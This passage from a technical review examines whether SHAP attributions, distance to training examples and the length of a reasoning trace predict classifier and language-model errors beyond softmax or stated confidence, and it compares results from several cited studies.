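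GradTrust ranked predictions better than softmax confidence on all 14 networks, measured by the area under a curve of accuracy against score. The margin also beat softmax on 13 of them, and it beat GradTrust on five of the six most accurate networks. For the widely used ViT-B/16, the areas were 86.0 for softmax, 87.8 for GradTrust and 88.7 for the margin. Comparing GradTrust only with softmax would not have shown that a simple subtraction does at least as well on this network.

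Prabhushankar and AlRegib also looked at photographs that the network had confidently misclassified. In some, the dataset's label was wrong, or the photograph contained both the labelled object and the predicted one. No explanation should be expected to flag these cases, so they limit the AUROC that any error signal can reach.

### When a strong signal adds little

Jha and colleagues, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib, compared their scores side by side with confidence. This comparison can't show how much their scores would add to confidence, because that depends on how much the two overlap.

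*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives an example of how much a signal can overlap with confidence. Its signal is an image's distance from training images, measured inside the network, rather than an attribution. Comparing each image only with training images of the predicted class, instead of the whole training set, raised the distance's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When the distance was combined with softmax confidence, the same change added only about 0.2 points, because the softmax probability already contained most of what the better distance had captured.

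Conversely, a score that is much worse than confidence when used alone may still add a lot if it catches errors that confidence misses. Heatmap statistics might do this, for example, by revealing that a confident network was relying on the background. Testing this requires the nested comparison described earlier.

### SHAP values and tabular data

The choice of baseline is especially important for tabular models. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) uses SHAP values in a way that is typical in this area. It studies classifiers that predict the outcome of a business process, such as an insurance claim. It computes SHAP values for a set of predictions, looks for combinations of features that often have high attributions when the classifier is wrong, and uses them to improve the classifier through retraining. An improvement after retraining would show that the SHAP values helped describe past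 errors, but not that they help predict new errors at a given confidence.

A direct test could involve training an error predictor on the vector of SHAP values for each case, but the confidence score can be calculated from these values. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) gives the example of a spam filter in which the SHAP values for the number of words, web links and numerical values in an email add up to the log-odds that it is spam. If they are −0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the log-odds are 1.0 and the probability is 73%.

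The vector also contains information about the features themselves. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), Thackshanaramana gives the formula for a linear model, in which feature j has the weight w_j:

SHAP value of feature j = w_j × (x_j − average of x_j)

Suppose each web link adds 0.4 to the log-odds and the average email has two links. An email with five links gets a SHAP value of 0.4 × (5 − 2) = 1.2 for that feature. Anyone who knows the formula can work backwards from 1.2 to five links, so in a linear model the SHAP values are just the original features on a new scale.

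Suppose that half the emails with 70% confidence have many links, and the filter classifies 60% of those correctly and 80% of the rest. This is the split from the worked example, so the SHAP values would add 0.035 bits to the confidence score. The number of links would add the same amount, because an error predictor made of decision trees could divide the emails in the same way with either set of inputs. The SHAP values therefore add nothing once both error predictors have the features.

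The confidence score alone is the right baseline for someone who sees only the score and the explanation. It is less suitable for judging whether the attributions themselves are useful, because the reader of a tabular prediction often already has the features. A loan officer, for example, usually has the applicant's income and debts on file, so the fair baseline is the confidence score plus the raw features.

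SHAP values could still beat this baseline in practice when the model isn't linear. If the outcome depends on the combination of education and experience, a model made of decision trees can learn this, and its SHAP value for education will then vary with experience. An error predictor with only a few hundred training cases might not find this pattern in the raw features, so the SHAP values could help it, though the benefit would shrink as the training set grew.

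An error predictor trained on one model's SHAP values may not work on another type of model. Thackshanaramana compared five models on 24 tabular datasets, using only cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of pairwise comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. In data on criminal defendants, for instance, SHAP attributed a high-risk prediction mainly to prior convictions in one model and to age in another. Two models that make the same prediction are both right or both wrong, so an attribution pattern that signals an error in one may be absent in the other.

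Thackshanaramana also proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation between several models' SHAP values for the same case. When the score was above 0.7, another model agreed with the explanation 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The score predicts whether an explanation is stable, but Thackshanaramana did not test whether it predicts errors. It might, but the paper suggests that disagreement is concentrated near decision boundaries, where confidence tends to be low anyway. A test would therefore need a confidence baseline, which should include the models' average probability, since anyone who can compute the reliability score already has it.

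## Does distance to training examples predict errors better than softmax confidence?

Distance to training examples can predict errors better than softmax confidence when the classifier is simple and each case has few features. For accurate image networks it usually does worse, though combining it with confidence can still predict errors slightly better than confidence alone.

### From similar examples to a score

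The training examples most similar to a new case can help explain a prediction by showing what the model may have learned from. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) use a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a network labelled "basketball". The ten most similar training images with that label showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. The football probably contributed to the prediction, since cropping it out changed the label to "racket", and the most similar training images with that label showed tennis players on grass.

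All ten images in a display like this come from the predicted class, so they can't directly show evidence for another class. To work as a warning, the display must be able to include such evidence. One method finds the nearest examples from any class and counts how many have the predicted label. Another compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the other classes. Either result can serve as a reliability score.

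### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define the trust score as

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest training case. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one, so the classifier may be wrong.

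Suppose a model predicts flu for two patients, both with 70% confidence. The first patient is at distance 2 from the nearest flu case in the training data and 3 from the nearest case of any other illness, so the trust score is 3/2 = 1.5. The second is at distance 4 from the nearest flu case and 2 from the nearest case of another illness, a cold, so the trust score is 2/4 = 0.5. The doctor should check the second patient first because that prediction has the lower trust score.

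A single unusual training case can distort the trust score. If one patient with a cold had been recorded as having flu, and the second patient was at distance 0.5 from that record, the trust score would be 2/0.5 = 4. Jiang and colleagues therefore filter each class before computing the score. For every training case, they measure how large a circle around it must be to contain ten cases of the same class, then remove a chosen share of the class, starting with the cases that have the largest circles. The mislabelled patient is far from most other flu cases, so the filter would probably remove that record.

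They prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it disagrees. The guarantee does not cover mistakes that even the best possible classifier makes, such as when two illnesses cause the same symptoms.

### Where the trust score beat confidence

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small public datasets, each with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. The cases with the lowest trust scores consistently included more errors than the same number of cases with the lowest confidence. On a dataset of digits, the advantage shrank as they trained the network longer and its accuracy rose.

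They then tried four larger image datasets: the MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, and its 100-category counterpart, CIFAR-100. They measured distance using the networks' logits, the values in the layer before the logits, and those same values compressed to 20 numbers. The trust score improved little or not at all on confidence for the first three datasets, and the result on CIFAR-100 was essentially negative. The choice of representation made little difference.

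One possible reason is high dimensionality, which *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) offers as an explanation for a similar drop on complex datasets. In the theory of Jiang and colleagues, part of the error in locating a class shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2D), where n is the number of training cases and D the number of dimensions. Halving that part takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about a trillion times as much in 20. However, they prove that the relevant D can be much smaller than the number of features if the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, as images may.

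Another possible reason is that in a well-trained network, each class already forms a separate cluster in the last layers, so the softmax probability reflects much the same geometry as the distances. This would also explain why the advantage shrank with more training.

Later results on tabular data were less favourable to the trust score than the original ones. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared it with confidence on three datasets, where the tasks were recognising printed letters, identifying types of land from satellite data, and predicting which credit-card customers would default. Each cell gives the AUROC of confidence, then that of the trust score.

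| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.853 / 0.958 | 0.939 / 0.910 | 0.907 / 0.885 |
| Land types | 0.881 / 0.916 | 0.903 / 0.885 | 0.844 / 0.881 |
| Card default | 0.652 / 0.616 | 0.689 / 0.597 | 0.690 / 0.602 |

The trust score did better in three of the nine comparisons, with its largest advantage for logistic regression on letters. Logistic regression can only draw straight boundaries between classes, so a letter's nearest neighbours probably identify it more reliably than the classifier does. On card defaults, the trust score did worse every time. Customers with similar finances may often differ in whether they default, which would make the nearest case a poor guide.

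In the same study, the trust score did better on two of three image datasets, with AUROCs of 0.964 against 0.905 on MNIST and 0.870 against 0.837 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result conflicts with the earlier one, perhaps because Xiong and colleagues used a weaker network than Jiang and colleagues, whose network was 99% accurate.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

The trust score uses one representation of the data. Papernot and McDaniel's method looks for neighbours in every layer of a network, on the theory that a wrong prediction often starts out near the right class in the early layers and drifts away from it later. For an input x and a possible label j, it finds the k nearest training cases in each layer and counts those with other labels:

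α(x, j) = Σ over layers (number of the k neighbours whose label is not j)

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and the candidate label is "4". If five neighbours in the first layer, four in the second and three in the third are 4s, then α, the number of neighbours with a different label, is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The method computes the same count for each case in a calibration set, using the case's true label. If 12 of 100 calibration cases have a count of 3 or more, the credibility of "4" is 12%. The method predicts the label with the highest credibility, and its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on digits, house numbers and traffic signs.

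Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and mostly tested unusual inputs. When they gave pictures of letters to the digit network, credibility averaged 6% and softmax confidence averaged 33%. When they gave CIFAR-10 photographs to the house-number network, the averages were 15% and 52%. These gaps are hard to interpret because credibility is a rank among calibration cases, while softmax confidence is meant to be a probability. A score can average lower on unfamiliar inputs without separating them from familiar ones any better.

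The early layers were most useful against one attack, which altered images of digits subtly but left the network classifying only 0.7% of them correctly. The neighbours gave the correct label for 94.4% of these images, but for only 16.8% of those altered by another attack.

Papernot and McDaniel plotted accuracy against softmax confidence and against credibility on ordinary test images. Confidence followed accuracy more closely, but it was above 0.8 for almost every image, while credibility was more spread out. This comparison measures calibration, so it doesn't show which score better ranks these images by their chance of error, or whether credibility improves predictions of error made from confidence alone.

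### Benchmarks with one protocol

New reliability scores tend to look best on the tests their inventors choose. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared many scores on six image datasets, using familiar images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. They measured the average error rate over all levels of coverage. No published method beat softmax confidence across the full set of tests. Softmax, sometimes averaged over repeated runs with dropout, was the best score or close to it everywhere except on new classes.

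Their benchmark included one score based on training data, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the average training case of a class, adjusted for how much the network's features vary and how they correlate. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the average error rate on familiar images was 1.4% with softmax and 2.1% with the distance. On new subtypes, it was 7.0% with softmax and 15.8% with the distance. The distance did better on some new classes. For a transformer trained on house numbers and tested with CIFAR-10 photographs mixed in, the average error rate was 5.3% with softmax and 4.9% with the distance.

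In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and Glocker (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets. They also found that no advanced method consistently beat softmax.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that researchers often worsen softmax confidence's performance by accident. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, very high probabilities round to exactly 1, which creates ties. This happened to 82% of a transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.859 to 0.949. A neighbour score that broke those ties could seem to add information beyond confidence when it only made up for the rounding.

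More recently, Shin and Kim tested the trust score on ImageNet networks under distribution shift. The table gives average AUROCs over 77 test sets of corrupted photographs, unusually difficult photographs, and pictures in other styles, such as paintings.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Trust score | Distance to images of any class | CANARY (softmax and distance combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
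| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8262 | 0.4939 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8357 | 0.5251 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8073 | 0.6837 | 0.8406 |

Distance to training images of any class comes from a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The method is also called deep kNN, but unlike Papernot and McDaniel's method of the same name, it ignores labels. On the ViT, this distance was slightly worse than guessing at predicting errors. An unusual photograph can be easy to classify, and a model can misclassify a typical-looking one.

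### Adding distance to confidence

Across 385 combinations of five networks and their test sets, the trust score alone matched or beat softmax's AUROC in only 17. CANARY, Shin and Kim's combined score, matched or beat softmax in 379 and trailed it by at most 0.0002 in the rest.

CANARY tries to measure only what softmax misses. It takes the values in the network's last hidden layer and removes the 512 directions in which the training images vary most, since these mostly separate the classes. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It then turns both this distance and the softmax confidence into percentile ranks, r_distance and r_softmax, where a higher rank means a more reliable prediction, and combines them:

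score = w ln(r_softmax) + (1 − w) ln(r_distance)

Shin and Kim choose the weight w on familiar validation images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so softmax always counted for more.

The gains in the table are 0.0008, 0.0045 and 0.0088. They tended to be larger where softmax ranked predictions less well. For example, of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, the one with the weaker softmax ranking gained 0.0042 and the other gained 0.0008. Gains were also largest on natural shifts, where softmax confidence can leave more grouping loss. But the baseline was a single softmax probability, and gains this small might disappear if the baseline also included the logits or the margin between the top two classes.

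Xiong and colleagues tested their method, NeighborAgg, on tabular data. It gives a small network both the classifier's probabilities for all classes and the new case's similarity to its nearest neighbours in each class. NeighborAgg had a higher AUROC than confidence in all nine comparisons from the earlier table, with gains of 0.004 to 0.138. They also trained a version on the probabilities alone, which is a much fairer baseline than the raw confidence score. The full version beat this baseline on each of seven tabular datasets, for both logistic regression and random forests.

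This is the clearest evidence that neighbours can add to confidence, but it has two limits. First, NeighborAgg learns to predict the true class, and its reliability score is the probability it gives to the original classifier's answer. It is therefore a second classifier, and part of its success may come from being more accurate than a weak original classifier. Second, similarities to neighbours carry information about the case's features that the baseline did not have. On card defaults with logistic regression, another trained error predictor that used no neighbours reached an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.676 for NeighborAgg.

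A poor combination of distance and confidence can rank predictions less accurately than confidence alone. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from each image's features to the average features of its predicted class. Distance predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. A logistic regression on confidence and entropy reached 0.924. Adding distance to the regression lowered this to 0.881 and raised the number of errors among the 5,000 predictions ranked most reliable from eight to 34.

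Distance may still contain extra information despite the drop. The regression had only 76 errors to learn from, and its Brier score barely changed, from 0.0533 to 0.0535. Gogulapati suggests that confident predictions have almost identical softmax probabilities, so even a modest weight on distance can reorder them. CANARY's percentile ranks spread those predictions out, which may be why it avoided the problem. Gogulapati's result comes from one training run and a very simple distance measure.

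### Influence scores

The training examples that affected a prediction most may differ from the ones most similar to the case. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a case would change if a training example were removed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) used them to find wrong labels in training data. It flipped 10% of the labels in a spam email dataset, then checked the emails with the most influence on their own loss first. Checking in this order repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

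Predicting an error on a new case is harder because the usual calculation needs the true label. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the model's predicted label instead. The method varies the network's weights slightly and measures whether the loss on the new input rises and falls with the loss on examples from a trusted set. If no trusted example shows this link, the input is suspicious. This method looks for anomalous inputs. No published study seems to have tested whether influence scores predict ordinary errors at a fixed level of confidence. Such a test would need a careful baseline because, with log loss, the loss for the predicted label depends only on the top softmax probability, so the score could partly repeat the model's confidence.

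### Training data and language models

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) adds information about neighbouring training examples to the last layer of a language model used for classification. The layer's score depends on matches with correctly predicted training examples, the distance to the training set, and the distance to the decision boundary. The distance to the boundary is similar to an ordinary confidence score, so comparing the full score with one based only on that distance would show how much the training examples help predict errors.

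*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tested models that generate text. Instead of looking for similar training examples, it counted how often sequences of words occurred in 1.3 trillion tokens of the RedPajama-INCITE models' training data. The counts predicted false answers only weakly on their own, but adding them to the models' log-probabilities could improve predictions, especially where the log-probabilities were unreliable. The counts included only exact matches, so a fact worded differently in the training data would have looked unfamiliar.

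## Does the length of written reasoning add to confidence?

Longer reasoning traces tend to end in wrong answers more often than shorter ones. In the most direct test so far, combining a trace's length with the model's stated confidence usually predicted errors better than either did alone. That test used six open models and mostly multiple-choice questions. Elsewhere, how well length predicts errors depends heavily on the kind of question.

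### Length and stated confidence side by side

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six come from the Qwen2.5 family, which allowed comparison with Qwen2.5 models that had no reasoning training (further training that teaches a model to write a long trace before it answers). Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. Eight had multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and general science, and two had factual questions with short free-form answers.

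The researchers used three prompts to ask the model for its confidence. It had to choose a phrase from a list of ten, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", give a number from 0 to 100, or list its five best guesses with a confidence for each. In every case the model stated its final confidence after reasoning, which makes the score a harder baseline to improve on than a confidence stated beforehand.

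The table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten datasets and three prompts.

| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT (32B) | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 (32B) | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 (32B) | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill (32B) | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
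| Nemotron (7B) | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
| OpenThinker3 (7B) | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.649 |

Reasoning length predicted errors about as well as stated confidence did for all six reasoning models, scoring within 0.03 of it on each and slightly higher on four. Length was a much worse predictor than stated confidence for the model without reasoning training.

The first two prompts could have made length look more predictive than it is. They told the model to assess its confidence inside the trace, so an unsure model might have written more only because it had more doubts to list. Devic and colleagues checked this with a prompt that asked only for the answer. Length's average AUROC changed by at most 0.005 for the three 32B models they tested.

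They also capped responses at 4,096 tokens. A response that hit the cap before reaching an answer would be among the longest and would presumably count as wrong, so the cap may have strengthened the link between length and error. *U-Space* partly addresses this concern because it allowed at least 32,768 tokens and excluded responses that were cut off. Length alone still had an average AUROC of 0.686 on four benchmarks with three newer models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1.

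### Combining the two scores

Devic and colleagues combined confidence and length with a simple algorithm:

1. Collect the stated confidence c and the trace length L for every answer to a dataset.
2. Standardise both, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
3. Add the standardised confidence to the standardised length, with length counted negatively because longer traces are more often wrong.

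The score is therefore

score = (c − average c)/(standard deviation of c) − (L − average L)/(standard deviation of L)

Suppose stated confidence averages 85 with a standard deviation of 10, and traces average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,500. An answer with a confidence of 90 and a trace of 1,500 tokens scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. An answer with the same confidence and a trace of 6,000 tokens scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. An answer with a confidence of 75 and a trace of 1,500 tokens scores −1 + 1 = 0, so it ranks above the more confident answer with the long trace.

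The algorithm doesn't need correct answers to learn from, but it needs a batch of responses to similar questions to set the averages. The combined score had the best AUROC in 110 of the 120 combinations of the four 32B reasoning models, three prompts and ten datasets.

The combined score always gives confidence and length equal weight, so it can still do worse than confidence alone where length is a weak signal. In the FolkTexts dataset, models predict from census data whether a person earns more than a certain amount. When Skywork-OR1 gave its confidence as a number, the AUROC was 0.728 for confidence, 0.564 for length and 0.691 for the two combined. An error predictor trained on both could have learned to give length less weight.

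A higher AUROC does not quite prove that length adds information. If answers stated at 100% confidence were right less often than those stated at 90%, length might improve the ranking just by correcting that order. Devic and colleagues address this with a heatmap of OpenThinker2's answers. Each row is one value of stated confidence, each column is a range of trace lengths, and each cell's colour shows the share of right answers. Accuracy changes along the rows, so it varies with length even among answers with the same stated confidence. The definition of extra information requires this comparison, although the study gives no figure in bits.

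The heatmap pools all ten datasets, and length may partly indicate which dataset a question came from, as passage length did for Kamath and colleagues. The AUROCs in the table don't have this problem, because the researchers computed them separately for each dataset and then averaged them.

Length helps partly by breaking ties between answers with the same confidence score. When asked for a number, Skywork-OR1 gave only multiples of five, most often 85 or 95, so many of its answers shared a score. The gain from length also depended on whether models stated their confidence as a phrase or a number. For the four 32B reasoning models, adding length raised the average AUROC from 0.685 to 0.746 with phrases, but only from 0.740 to 0.763 with numbers. Asking for a number instead of a phrase helped almost as much as adding length to the phrase.

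Some gain remained with every prompt, which fits other signs that reasoning length and confidence measure different things. Devic and colleagues found only a loose correlation between the two. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that confidence did not change consistently with reasoning length across models.

### Why are long traces more often wrong?

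Devic and colleagues attribute the effect largely to forking tokens. A language model picks each token from a probability distribution. When many tokens are plausible, rather than one having nearly all the probability, the distribution has high entropy and the text could go in very different directions. Forking tokens are those that tend to appear at such points, and typical examples are "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait".

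To find forking tokens, the researchers estimated the entropy at each position from the 30 most probable tokens. They then averaged the entropy for each token and kept the 50 tokens with the highest averages, ignoring any that appeared in fewer than 20 responses. The number of forking tokens in a trace was closely related to its length, with a median rank correlation above 0.8 for the two reasoning models they examined. The count also predicted errors about as well as length did. For OpenThinker2, the average AUROC was 0.738 for the count, 0.728 for length and 0.739 for both together. On the general-knowledge dataset MMLU, counting only the word "maybe" gave 0.786, compared with 0.787 for length.

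These results fit the idea that traces grow long because the model keeps reaching points where it could continue in several ways, but they don't establish it. The count of forking tokens may predict errors only because it correlates with trace length. Althoubi found this for hedging words, some of which are also forking tokens.

Length may predict errors simply because harder questions take more steps and also produce more errors. Devic and colleagues tested this on 10,000 maths problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Right answers had longer traces on harder problems, but among problems with the same rating, length still predicted OpenThinker2's errors better than chance. The ratings are only a rough control, since two problems that GPT-4o rates alike may not be equally hard for OpenThinker2. Comparing several attempts at the same problem would be a stricter test. For someone who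 only wants to find errors, though, length is useful even if it only reflects difficulty, provided the confidence score doesn't already account for difficulty.

The training method could also create the link. Many reasoning models learn through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and rewards the better ones. GRPO divides each answer's reward or penalty by the answer's length. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.002 per token for a wrong answer of 500 tokens, but 0.0005 per token for one of 2,000. Training therefore favours longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter answers when it is right.

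A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division. Devic and colleagues trained the same 7B model with each method on maths problems, then tested both versions on their ten datasets. Trace length had an average AUROC of 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. On trivia questions, wrong traces were on average 3.6 times as long as right ones after GRPO, but only 1.3 times after Dr. GRPO. The division seems to have made some wrong answers extremely long without making length better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

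So length can become more informative without this bias, but the improvement of 0.033 is small. The 32B reasoning models in the table are 0.07 to 0.14 above the model without reasoning training. These reasoning models learned at least partly from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and Devic and colleagues acknowledge that Skywork-OR1 could have picked up a length bias this way. The experiment does not show how much the bias contributed in the larger models.

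### Switching reasoning on and off

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training fundamentally changes how length relates to accuracy. Althoubi disagrees, based on a study that separates the act of reasoning from other differences between models. Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in their training data, and often in size, but Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights.

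The study used eight models, counting Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B twice each, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The other four are two sizes of Olmo-3-Think, which always reasons, and two of Gemma-3, which has had no reasoning training. Three of the five benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) are open-ended competition maths. The other two, GPQA-Diamond and the ten-option MMLU-Pro, are multiple choice. The 74,944 answers mentioned earlier came from these models and benchmarks.

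Length here means all the tokens a model writes, including the working it shows in its answer when reasoning is off. Qwen3 wrote about 6,300 tokens per problem with reasoning on and 1,400 with it off.

On MATH-500, length predicted errors very well with or without reasoning. Its AUROC was between 0.857 and 0.897 for the four reasoning models and between 0.838 and 0.929 for the other four, with Gemma-3-27B the highest. Switching reasoning on may help a little, since it raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.868 for the smaller Qwen3 and from 0.854 to 0.865 for the larger one.

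Althoubi did not collect stated confidence, so these AUROCs measure how well length alone predicts errors, not what it adds to a confidence score. Agreement was usually the stronger signal, and when Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals, agreement received much more weight than length in every model.

### Answer format

Across all eight models, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on the open-ended maths benchmarks, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on the multiple-choice ones. Althoubi argues that this difference reconciles the two studies. Models have to write out their working on competition maths, and hard problems need much more of it than easy ones, so length varies widely with difficulty. On knowledge questions, a model can choose an option after a sentence or two whether or not it knows the answer.

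Devic and colleagues used mostly questions of the second type, where reasoning training has a larger effect on how much a model writes. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 755 characters for right answers and 886 for wrong ones, while the reasoning-trained Skywork-OR1 averaged 2,666 and 4,601. Reasoning training may therefore make length informative on questions that a model would otherwise answer briefly, whereas the same pattern appears on maths problems without it.

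Lucky guesses also lower the AUROC on multiple-choice questions, but they can't account for the whole gap. With ten options they have little effect, and the AUROC ceilings Althoubi calculated for MMLU-Pro are all about 0.98 or higher.

However, the usefulness of length may depend less on question format than on how much trace lengths vary within a dataset and how closely they follow difficulty. All of Althoubi's open-ended problems are maths, so the study can't separate format from subject. For OpenThinker2, Devic and colleagues found an average AUROC for length of about 0.82 on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and about 0.73 on NonambigQA, which asks for free answers. Asking the same problems in both formats would help show how much format matters.

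Length also became less reliable when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks pooled. Its AUROC fell for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Overfitting can't be the cause, because measuring length involves no fitting. Two of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, which explains some of the fall. Pooling probably explains more, because a length that is normal on one benchmark can suggest an error on another. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged about 16,000 tokens on AIME and 4,900 on MMLU-Pro, so a cut-off of 10,000 tokens would flag most AIME answers and few of the others. Standardising length within each benchmark, as Devic and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires knowing which kind of question the model is answering.

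### Questions that are too hard

Length doesn't always predict accuracy on open-ended questions. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 4,428 maths problems from Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. The models got about 70% right on Omni-MATH, and accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points for every additional 1,000 words of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and by 3 points for Claude. Both got about 9% right on Humanity's Last Exam, and accuracy showed no clear relationship with length.

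Stated confidence could not replace length there, since it exceeded accuracy by roughly 80 percentage points. The study did not compare answers with the same stated confidence, so even the Omni-MATH result doesn't show that length helps predict errors beyond what stated confidence already predicts.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that length predicts errors only on questions within a model's abilities. Similarly, Devic and colleagues found that both length and stated confidence had lower AUROCs on datasets where accuracy was low. But low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because with reasoning off, the Qwen3 models solved only about one in five AIME problems, and length still had an AUROC of at least 0.757. Humanity's Last Exam also mixes many subjects, and if answers are usually longer in some subjects than in others, this could hide a relationship between length and errors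 within each subject. Newer models that can answer more of these questions may give a different result.

### When the grader penalises length

A biased grader can make length seem to predict errors when it doesn't. Researchers often grade free-form answers automatically by comparing them with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the two share, and its F1 version lowers the score for extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the longer answer is marked wrong even though it is right, so length appears to have predicted an error.

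Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. Length is unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks 30 of the 50 long right answers wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.66, about the same as length's AUROC for R1-Distill.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random grading mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any signal, while mistakes related to a signal systematically raise or lower its AUROC. They also compared seven graders on four datasets and four models. Answer length looked competitive with established confidence measures when the grader compared words or sentence meanings, but it ranked last when another language model judged the answers. The language-model judges also agreed best with human ratings of 450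 answers.

This bias is unlikely to explain the main results on trace length. Devic and colleagues used a language model as the judge and told the models to keep their final answers concise. Most of their questions were also multiple choice, which limits the length of the answers.

Althoubi required an exact match with the right number or option letter, so extra words couldn't cause a right answer to be marked wrong. However, the grader marked a value wrong if it matched none of the options, and the Gemma models gave such values more often in long responses. That makes length look like a somewhat better predictor of errors for Gemma on the multiple-choice benchmarks, but it doesn't affect the maths results.

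### Confidence scores that already contain length

How much length can add also depends on whether the confidence score already reflects it. *U-Space* sorted responses into ten groups by length and computed each score's AUROC within the groups, where a score that relies on length should do worse. The AUROC of TokUR, which makes small random changes to a model's weights and adds up the resulting uncertainty over all tokens, fell from 0.696 to 0.602. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers agree in meaning, fell only from 0.678 to 0.660. Length therefore probably has more to add to semantic entropy than to TokUR, although the study didn't combine length with either score.

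An experiment with Gemma 4 shows how the length of reasoning affects confidence scores. The researchers kept 24 factual questions and their answers fixed, and filled the reasoning with counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) for up to 20,000 tokens. As the filler grew, scores that add up uncertainty over tokens indicated more doubt. Scores that average uncertainty over tokens indicated less, because counting is predictable.

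The probability of the whole response is a score of the first type, since every extra token lowers it. In the comparison with forking tokens, its average AUROC for OpenThinker2 was 0.744, slightly above the 0.728 for length. Devic and colleagues did not test response probability and length together, but length would probably add less to this score than it did to stated confidence.

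## Do the words and structure of the reasoning add anything beyond its length?

Some features of a reasoning trace's wording and structure still correlate with wrong answers after researchers control for length, but which features do so varies by task. Researchers have seldom compared these features with a confidence score, so most of the evidence is about what they add beyond length.

### Words that go with wrong answers

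Vanhoyweghen and colleagues searched the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for words that predict errors. They reduced words to their dictionary forms and kept those that appeared in at least 300 traces for each model on each benchmark, Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam. For each word they then computed

relative accuracy = (accuracy of answers whose traces contain the word) / (accuracy of all answers)

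Averaged over both models and both benchmarks, the lowest values were 0.59 for "complexity", 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.72 for "hard". DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems overall, but only about 30% of those on which it wrote "guess". Claude solved 69% overall and 55% of those on which it wrote "guess".

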